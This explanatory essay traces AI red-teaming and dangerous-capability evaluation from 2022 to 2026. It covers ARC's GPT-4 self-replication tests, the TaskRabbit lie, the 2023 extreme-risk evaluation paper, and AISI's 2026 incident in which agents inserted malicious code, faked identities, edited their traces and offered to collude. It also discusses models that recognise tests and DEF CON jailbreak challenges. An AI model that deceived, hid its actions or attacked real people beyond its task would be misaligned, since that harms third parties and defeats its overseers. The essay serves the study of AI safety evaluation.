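Anthropic published a large red-teaming study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, in 2022. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

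The workers did not know which model they were attacking. The researchers used four types, each in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion weights:

| Type of model | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model with one sample conversation to imitate | No harder to attack at larger sizes |
| Prompted | The same, with 14 samples of good behaviour | About as easy to attack as the plain model |
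| Rejection sampling | The model wrote 16 replies, and a second model picked the two least harmful | Hardest to attack, though often because it was evasive |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Further training rewarded replies that the second model scored as harmless | Harder to attack at larger sizes |

The last result is weaker than it looks because it relies on scores from an automatic harmlessness rater, and Anthropic had trained these models to score well with that kind of rater. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size.

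People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. When four people rated the same conversations on the five-point scale, their agreement score was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. About 50 workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Some saved time by reusing a template, such as a request for insults in which they changed only the group being insulted.

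The workers' biggest limitation was their lack of expertise. A crowdworker who gets bomb-making instructions from a model probably cannot tell whether they would work. Nobody in the study asked for malicious computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff also found a type of attack missing from the data, in which they asked the model to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialist organisations, and noted that most companies have strong reasons to keep such findings to themselves.

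### OpenAI's outside experts

OpenAI had specialists test its image generator DALL-E 2, and later GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began recruiting testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and brought in more than 50 experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and law.

The weapons experts asked GPT-4 and search engines the same questions. GPT-4 shortened their research, in some cases by several hours without loss of accuracy. But its longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and the experts could not get it to design a new biochemical substance. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at writing code to exploit them.

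Another tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry databases and a purchasing tool, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, yet the compound arrived at the tester's home. This purchase was harmless, but the same steps could lead to a dangerous chemical. An expert examining only the model's written answers would not have learned how the supplier behaved.

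OpenAI chose the experts who red-teamed GPT-4 and wrote the published account of the testing. It acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its selection probably influenced which risks they explored. After testing similar versions earlier, OpenAI tested the launch version internally on 10 March 2023 and released it four days later.

### What ARC Evals asked of GPT-4 and Claude

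One of OpenAI's outside testers was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that worked on the theory of AI alignment. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2021. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led its evaluation project, ARC Evals, which aimed to give early warning of models with dangerous capabilities and had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could gain resources and copy itself. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but a model that could rent servers elsewhere and install copies there might be very hard to stop.

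GPT-4 produces only text, so ARC connected it to a simple program that ran the commands it wrote and returned the results. The model could reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server and given a little money and an account for a language model API, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included sending a deceptive email to a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on its current server.

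The versions of GPT-4 that ARC tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. But, as with the three-digit sums, a modest improvement at each step could greatly increase the chance of completing the whole task. If replication takes ten steps and a model completes each one 70 per cent of the time, it gets through all ten about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time.

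Fine-tuning might have produced such an improvement, but OpenAI had not let ARC fine-tune the model. ARC also never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Both abilities mattered for replication. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that judging these risks reliably would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

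ARC Evals later published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which tested agents built on GPT-4 and on Claude, Anthropic's model, on 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers did not treat this as an upper limit on the risk, since better tools or training might have produced more capable agents from the same models.

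### The TaskRabbit episode

The best-known part of ARC's work involved TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out computer programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether GPT-4 was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

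GPT-4 could therefore tell a lie that fit the situation and fooled a real person. OpenAI reported no instruction to lie, so the episode is also some evidence about the model's inclinations, although ARC was mainly testing its abilities.

ARC had set GPT-4 the task of using services like TaskRabbit, so the exchange is not evidence that the model had decided by itself to hire a human. OpenAI presented the exchange as an illustration and warned that it had hand-picked the examples in its report, so the exchange can't be used to estimate how often the model would lie. The same tests found the model ineffective at replication, although it succeeded at this one step.

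### From ARC Evals to METR

ARC tested GPT-4 at OpenAI's invitation and had no power over the model's release. OpenAI decided which versions ARC saw, and ARC's results were still preliminary when the model came out. The public first learned of those results from OpenAI's report.

In 2023 ARC Evals became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). According to METR, it has since worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it model access and usage credits. Barnes has written that METR never meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Its top priority was to develop the science of evaluation.

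METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4's was about four minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about 400 times as long, but the ratio is rough because METR has changed its tasks since it measured GPT-4. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

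Models did worse at some work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks make testing more expensive. Having three people each attempt 100 tasks of 27 hours would take 8,100 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. At the current pace of progress, tasks of that length would become too easy for new models within months.

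METR also gets much deeper access than ARC had in 2023. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks in 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That autumn it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

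But readers could check little of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and reveal where redactions mattered, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing.

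### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on what a company's employees are willing to tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, links them to the Hugging Face investigation. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The three accused the company of putting its own interests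 before safety. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared or how, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. METR's report had come out weeks before the dismissals. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the company sets the rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator and decides who has broken them. Employees who are unsure of the limits now have a strong reason to say less, and METR could not know what they had left out.

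### A non-profit or a state?

In early 2023 a small non-profit like ARC had advantages over a government in testing AI. ARC could start as soon as a company agreed, without a new law or a procurement process, while the US Air Force was still improvising its tests of much simpler AI. ARC's staff also knew how developers worked. A company risks less by showing an unfinished model to an evaluator that cannot fine it, so it may show it more. A non-profit can also develop a test for a danger that no minister has yet asked about, as ARC did with self-replication.

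The first argument against relying on non-profit evaluators is that they cannot block a release. If ARC had found that GPT-4 could copy itself, it could have warned OpenAI and perhaps the public, but OpenAI could still have released the model. A non-profit puts pressure on a company mainly by publishing its findings, so redactions can greatly weaken its influence. A government official with legal powers could read the company's trade secrets in confidence and delay a release without publishing them. Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons, which a tester may need to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. Legislators can also question an official about a decision to allow a release.

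A government team would need legal powers to avoid depending on the same goodwill as ARC, and skilled staff to learn much from better access. A stronger arrangement would have specialists develop the tests and a public authority secure access and decide how to act on the results. METR already does some of the specialists' work as a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, and it gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office.

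## The May 2023 paper on evaluating models for extreme risks

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Shevlane and 20 colleagues proposed making tests like ARC's a routine part of training and releasing AI models. They wanted developers to look for dangerous abilities and harmful inclinations at every stage, and to delay, change or abandon a model if the results were bad enough.

Ten of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. The other eight came from universities and non-profits, and included Jess Whittlestone, Paul Christiano of ARC and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal. The authors credit useful discussions at an online session on the paper's subject and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations, both in February 2023. Jade Leung of OpenAI, one of the workshop's three organisers,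 is also an author. Beth Barnes of ARC Evals and Eric Horvitz, who had served on the National Security Commission on AI, commented on the paper, so people behind several earlier proposals contributed to it.

### What counts as extreme

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme risks as those of harm on a very large scale, even relative to how widely people use the model. Its examples are tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, and political disruption such as a war between states. It also includes a serious decline in the quality of public debate, which would be harder to measure afterwards than deaths or dollars because it has no obvious unit.

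"Model evaluation for extreme risks" excludes harm from a model doing an important job badly, such as a chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong, because ordinary accuracy tests already address it. It also excludes structural risk, because this depends mostly on how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy, and testing the model reveals less about it.

As evidence that the remaining risks deserved attention, the paper cited a 2022 survey in which 36 per cent of researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey measured opinion and does not show how likely such a catastrophe is. The paper also observed that very few existing tests covered risks on this scale, which was easier to verify.

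### Nine capabilities and a rule for judging them

The plan has developers ask whether a model is capable of extreme harm and whether it is inclined to cause it. For capability, Shevlane and colleagues list nine things to test, without claiming that the list is complete:

| Capability | What a tester might look for |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in software while avoiding detection |
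| Deception | Telling a believable lie and remembering what to withhold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Talking people into false beliefs or unethical acts |
| Political strategy | Planning how to gain influence when many others are competing for it |
| Weapons acquisition | Giving workable instructions for making a biological weapon |
| Long-horizon planning | Carrying out plans with many steps and adapting when something goes wrong |
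| AI development | Building new AI systems that have dangerous abilities |
| Situational awareness | Telling whether it is in training, under test or in ordinary use |
| Self-proliferation | Earning money, renting computers and running copies of itself |

Most of the listed capabilities would help someone gain influence or threaten other people's security. Situational awareness is included because it would help a misaligned model escape human oversight. The authors expected combinations of capabilities to be the most dangerous. They also pointed out that a user or a hired worker can supply an ability the model lacks, as a TaskRabbit worker did when GPT-4 needed a CAPTCHA solved. A tester therefore can't conclude that a model is safe just because it lacks one capability on the list.

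Tests of inclination would check whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down or colludes with other AI systems against people, and whether it holds out against malicious users. Asking the model is not enough, because it could write that it has no objection to being switched off and still try to prevent it when it has a real chance. The authors suggested studying the network's internal workings and testing the model's behaviour in many settings, including honeypots, which are situations set up to tempt a model into misbehaving.

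They also gave a rule of thumb that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. A model that knows enough to guide an amateur through making a pathogen would therefore count as highly dangerous even if it refused every such request in testing. The refusals count only at the next step, when the developer has to show that its controls are strong enough for release. This order seems right, since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The rule's weakness is that they never specify how much capability is "sufficient", and they give no scores or thresholds for any of the nine capabilities.

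### One model through the whole process

The developer of a hypothetical model called Heron has a set of 50 hacking tasks and decides in advance to treat any model that solves 25 or more as highly dangerous.

Before training Heron, the developer tests three smaller models, built with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute planned for Heron. They solve 2, 4 and 8 tasks. The score doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so the developer forecasts that Heron will solve 16 tasks and goes ahead with training.

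The developer repeats the test at intervals during training. Halfway through, Heron solves 22 tasks, when the trend predicted about 13. The developer pauses the run to investigate and finds a large collection of attack code in the training data. It removes the code, returns to an earlier saved version and continues. It could instead have settled for a smaller model. Training Heron to fail the 50 tasks would have lowered the score without removing the danger, and the authors warn against such superficial fixes. They also advise developers to have other work ready for chips left idle by a pause, and not to promise investors a release date.

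The finished model solves 17 tasks. Three groups now test it: an internal team that is independent of Heron's developers and reports directly to the company's leaders, outside researchers with API access, and an independent auditor. The auditor fine-tunes Heron on similar problems, which raises the model's score to 28. Heron therefore counts as highly dangerous under the rule, although the version customers would use scores below the threshold.

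Next the outside researchers give Heron 400 office tasks, each with somebody else's password in a file. Heron uses the password in 3 of them. That is less than 1 per cent, but at the same rate, a million such tasks a day would lead to 7,500 unauthorised logins. The developer goes back to work on the problem, and the researchers test again.

If the new results are good enough, the developer releases Heron in stages. At first only 20 vetted security firms can use it. They can't fine-tune it, and a person has to approve each command it runs. The paper lists nine such settings that a developer can tighten or loosen, including the number of users, the tools the model can use and how closely the developer watches its output. The developer loosens them as evidence of safety accumulates.

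After release, the developer learns from monitoring that customers have connected Heron to a scanning program, and that together the two can break into systems that neither could alone. The developer blocks the combination while it designs a new test for it. When the developer later wants to give Heron a web browser, it tests that version before launch. It could withdraw the model at any point.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in a December 2026 article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening.

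### Requests to developers and to governments

Shevlane and colleagues asked frontier developers to invest in research on these evaluations, write internal policies for acting on the results, give outsiders access to models and help policymakers understand the risks. They also proposed that developers report worrying results to one another and to regulators. Developers might need to test a model before their own engineers used it, since a coding assistant could insert subtle flaws into a company's software.

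The paper is firm with developers, who "should" do these things, and softer with policymakers, who "could":

1. Track dangerous capabilities and progress in alignment, perhaps through a formal reporting process.
2. Invest in outside evaluation, and bring developers, academics and officials together to discuss it.
3. Require external audits of highly capable general-purpose models and of their developers' risk assessments.
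4. Write these evaluations into the rules for releasing AI, and make clear that nobody should deploy a model that poses extreme risks.

The tracking request cites Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan but goes further, because developers' reports could cover models not yet available to customers. Developers, researchers and auditors would do the testing, and none of the requests is for a government laboratory, although the authors imagined that a regulator might one day have to approve risky training runs. The audits and release rules would need legal force, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said that it did not aim to mandate requirements for developers.

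### Limits the authors admitted

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" described evaluation as necessary but not sufficient, and several of the problems it listed have since become easier to see. One is that a model can have undiscovered abilities. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that it did much better on some problems if it wrote out its reasoning. AISI reported a related problem in 2026. Raising the limit on the compute an agent may use during a test changes its measured capability, and even how fast the frontier seems to be moving.

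Another problem was the shortage of outside evaluators. There are more now, but giving them access to models creates risks. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on how to reduce those risks. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" also warned that testers cannot foresee every way a model could cause a disaster, that some abilities appear only in larger models, and that the danger depends partly on the world outside the model, including tools that other people have yet to build.

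Their last worry was that people would trust good results too much. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concedes that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading such tests as a scientist reads an experiment, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the result supports. Heron's result of 17 out of 50 supports little beyond a claim about those 50 tasks without the auditor's fine-tuning.

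### Harm from the tests themselves

The authors warned that testing can also make things worse. Publishing a result, a set of test questions or a technique for drawing out an ability could help someone build a weapon, and even learning that something is possible can help an attacker. Sharing results could also show a company that its competitors are ahead and tempt it to cut corners on safety. The authors therefore suggested that developers tell one another promptly about alignment problems but report capabilities only when a model crosses a high threshold.

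A third hazard is that models could learn to pass tests without becoming safer, much as Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. This could happen even if nobody trains on the test questions, because developers who keep abandoning models that fail may end up favouring training methods that produce models good at appearing safe.

The last hazard is that a test may hurt someone, which nearly happened at AISI in July 2026. The institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

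AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, describes how staff then found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project (free software that volunteers maintain in public). The agent created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The report also describes an agent that left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

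Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. That average is misleading, because the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment. No one had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt gave the agent the false impression that it could succeed only by going beyond the task, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

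*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* called in May 2023 for safety protocols during tests and for tight control and monitoring of risky models' network access, so the danger was foreseeable. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warned in August 2025 that more capable models are harder to test safely. The institute admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

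AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. The live monitoring addresses a criticism from Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that detection after the fact would not be enough (quoted in Muncaster, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, 2026).

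Other testers had made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because an outside evaluator had misconfigured its test environment. The company blamed poor operational security, but also the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task and their "motivated reasoning", which meant reaching conclusions that happened to let them continue.

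### Models that recognise tests

AISI's researchers wanted to know whether the attack was a freak event, and this time they used simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider who had nothing to do with the task:

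| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

So the attack happened more than once. But the percentages are hard to interpret, because models can notice something artificial about their situation and change their behaviour. A model that concludes the internet it sees is fake may attack more freely than it would in reality, which would make the test exaggerate the danger. The test would understate the danger if the model held back because it concluded that someone was checking its behaviour.

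GPT-6 Astra illustrates the first possibility. In 89 per cent of its runs, it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for each of the others. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent may therefore be higher than its rate in a real challenge, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

The second possibility affects Anthropic's newer models. They attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. The error could be large. If a model recognised 95 per cent of tests and behaved well in all of those, but attacked in a fifth of the rest, its measured rate would be 1 per cent, while its rate in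 situations it took to be real could be 20 per cent.

This is close to a concern in the 2023 plan, that a model could detect when it is being tested and change its behaviour accordingly. The findings do not establish that any model was deliberately deceiving its testers, and the newer models may really be safer. The researchers also relied on the models' written reasoning, and a model could detect a test without mentioning it there.

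Making tests more realistic would help, but it is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. The incident in July had yielded unusually good evidence because the people and websites were real. Restricting internet access has made the institute's tests safer, but it may also make them easier for a capable model to recognise.

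A second experiment supports the May 2023 paper's distrust of a model's assurances about its own inclinations. The researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project and edited the summary it was using as a memory of its work. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 answered more often as evidence was added that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it resumed the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the acceptable rate was zero. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked after saying, when asked, that this would harm real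 people.

### Objections to the plan

Thirteen of the 21 authors worked for companies whose models would be tested under the plan. They gave those companies the largest role, writing that there was "no substitute" for a developer's internal evaluations, and until regulators stepped in, each developer would decide which results were bad enough to stop a release. A company could follow every step, set a lenient threshold and present the outcome as rigorous. But the authors also asked governments to impose audits on their employers and to keep the most dangerous models off the market, which they probably would have left out if they had written the paper only for the companies' benefit. The conflict of interest is a good reason to want testers who don't work for the developer. AISI argues that state bodies can add knowledge of national security, and AISI detected and disclosed Mythos 5's attack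 on the open-source project.

The charge that the harms were speculative was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The best evidence then included a survey and a model that had fooled one TaskRabbit worker. Since then, agents pursuing a goal have used hacking and deception against real people without being told to. These incidents are still far less severe than tens of thousands of deaths. They support the paper's claim that dangerous abilities and inclinations can appear without a developer intending them, but they are little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

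Leaving out structural and everyday harms is easier to defend as a division of labour than as a set of priorities, since other researchers were already testing for bias and inaccuracy. But a government that could afford only one testing team would have to choose, and the plan offers no help in weighing a rare catastrophe against wrong medical advice that reaches patients every day. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition of extreme harm, which includes a decline in public debate. Millions of people using a model could cause such a decline even if the model passed every test of manipulation, and this is the kind of structural effect the paper leaves out.

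The remaining objection is that a test can't prove a model safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that success on a task establishes a lower limit on what a model can do. Failure is weaker evidence, as Heron's jump from 17 tasks to 28 illustrates. The May 2023 paper accepts this for capabilities but is more ambitious about alignment. It expresses the hope that testing, together with other methods, could eventually establish with high confidence that even a very capable model is not dangerously misaligned. The evidence from 2026 makes that goal look further away, since the models that did best were often the ones that suspected they were being tested.

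Predictions about the next model are even weaker. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that developers can only infer a future model's abilities from those of existing models. If Heron's developer had relied on its forecast of 16 tasks and skipped the check halfway through training, it would have found the attack code much later, or not at all.

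## Government plans in Washington and London, spring 2023

When Shevlane and colleagues published their paper in May 2023, officials in Washington and London were already drawing up their own plans, some for testing language models and others for regulating them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and GPT-4 in March, and politicians now had to answer questions about the technology. The British taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute began as a plan to give Britain its own AI capability.

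### The Commerce Department's request for comment

On 13 April the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, published a request for comment on AI accountability. In the notice (Federal Register, 2023), NTIA asked what would give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system was legal, effective and safe, and how supposed accountability measures might hide risks. NTIA was gathering material for a report rather than drafting a rule.

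NTIA received more than 1,440 comments. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) counted about 1,250 from individuals, nearly half of whom were alarmed that companies were training AI on copyrighted work without permission, payment or credit. Most of the detailed ideas about testing were in comments from roughly 175 organisations. Industry sent about 48 per cent of the organisations' comments, advocacy groups 37 per cent and research bodies 15 per cent.

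Many organisations agreed that riskier systems needed closer scrutiny and that outside testers had too little access. They disagreed about what should be compulsory. The AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, wanted mandatory audits, while the US Chamber of Commerce thought voluntary commitments would be enough. Microsoft supported licences for foundation models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to concentrate on the businesses that deploy AI systems, because their decisions have the most influence on how the systems affect the public.

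ARC, the parent of ARC Evals, made one of the most demanding requests for access. It argued that auditors should be able to do anything a thief could do with a stolen model, including fine-tuning it.

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* asked the government to require outside red teaming before developers released an advanced model, through NIST or through researchers with API access. Before starting a large training run, developers would also register it confidentially with their home government and describe the model, the computers and their safety plans. Once researchers had worked out a risk threshold, developers would have to test every model against it. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would halt deployment and notify regulators.

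NTIA published its report in March 2024. It recommended that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems, in some cases before release, and that the federal government build the capacity to do evaluations itself. The United States had already announced its AI safety institute, so the report cannot have prompted it, although officials had been able to read the comments since the previous summer.

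### Anthropic's case for a bigger NIST

A week after NTIA's request, Anthropic published its memo asking Congress for more NIST funding. The company had reviewed NIST's budget submissions and found that Congress had last met the agency's request for AI staff in the 2020 budget, which led to 12 new posts at the start of 2021. Staffing had been flat since early 2022. NIST's requests for more AI money had also shrunk, from an extra $25 million in its 2021 budget to an extra $5 million for 2024.

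Anthropic recommended giving NIST 22 more posts and $15 million more than in 2023. NIST had already requested about 11 of those posts and $5 million of the money, so Anthropic was asking Congress to add 11 posts and $10 million to the agency's request. Anthropic said 22 posts would double the number of people working on AI programmes at NIST. These figures are approximate because NIST's budget combined AI with other work in some years.

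With the money, NIST could check whether existing tests were scientifically valid and design new ones. Anthropic told NTIA that one test of social bias had taken eight academics six months, or about two and a half person-years. At that rate, if all 22 new staff worked only on such tests, they could produce about nine a year.

Anthropic also proposed a voluntary testbed for language models, based on the face recognition test. Developers could use it to catch risks before release and to compare their models with the best available. The memo doesn't explain whether developers would send NIST their weights, as face recognition companies send their software, or only let the agency query the models. That choice determines whether NIST can keep its test questions secret, as the face recognition test had shown.

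Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), a post accompanying the memo, called more money for NIST a "shovel ready" idea, compared with proposals for a new agency or a pause in AI development. It described measurement as a step towards regulation, not a replacement for it. Anthropic's comment to NTIA supports that reading, since it asked for compulsory red teaming, while the memo had asked only for a voluntary testbed.

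### The DEF CON exercise

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) listed seven developers that had agreed to let the public attack their models at DEF CON, a hacker convention held every August in Las Vegas. The announcement stressed the value of testing independent of both government and the companies.

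Three non-profit and community groups, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, organised the event. Their Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, describes the arrangements. Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, on a platform built by Scale AI. Eight companies supplied models. One challenge was to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. In another, the model played a systems administrator, and the participant had to talk it into granting administrator rights. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and judges awarded points.

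Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. They submitted 6,384 attempts, of which graders accepted 2,702, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. That is 42 per cent, although the same slides give the acceptance rate as 45 per cent. The following year ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported success rates for particular challenges:

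| What participants tried to get from the model | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| A mistake in mathematics | 76% |
| An invented place described as real | 61% |
| False information about the law | 45% |
| Unequal treatment caused by overcorrecting for bias | 40% |
| A claim that some group of people is worth less than others | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 20% |

People submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so the 76 per cent is not the models' error rate in mathematics. Across all the challenges, about 15 per cent of conversations led to an accepted submission. Participants were trying to make the models fail, so even this lower figure does not measure how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

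Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, the attack that many people would try first, failed in all 580 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.5 per cent, by the same calculation used for the truck-finding software. But they were far from independent, because participants were repeating a well-known trick on eight different models.

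Starting from a false premise worked much better. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, and the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. This may be the exercise's most useful result, because a user who believed a false premise could ask the same kind of question. A specialist looking for help with weapons would have had no reason to try it.

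The exercise was much less useful for comparing products. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the final report's explanation that the data did not identify which company's model produced each reply. Some companies had also supplied research models with little safety training, and others complete systems with extra safeguards. Companies at DEF CON did not have to explain bad scores, unlike the developers in NIST's face recognition test.

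The challenges came from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out principles on matters such as privacy and discrimination, and none specifically tested for help with weapons or malicious code. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, described the participation of people from different backgrounds, including community college students, as an advantage. The participants were well suited to finding bias and misinformation, but few could have judged instructions for making a pathogen. Ganguli and colleagues had met the same limitation with their crowdworkers.

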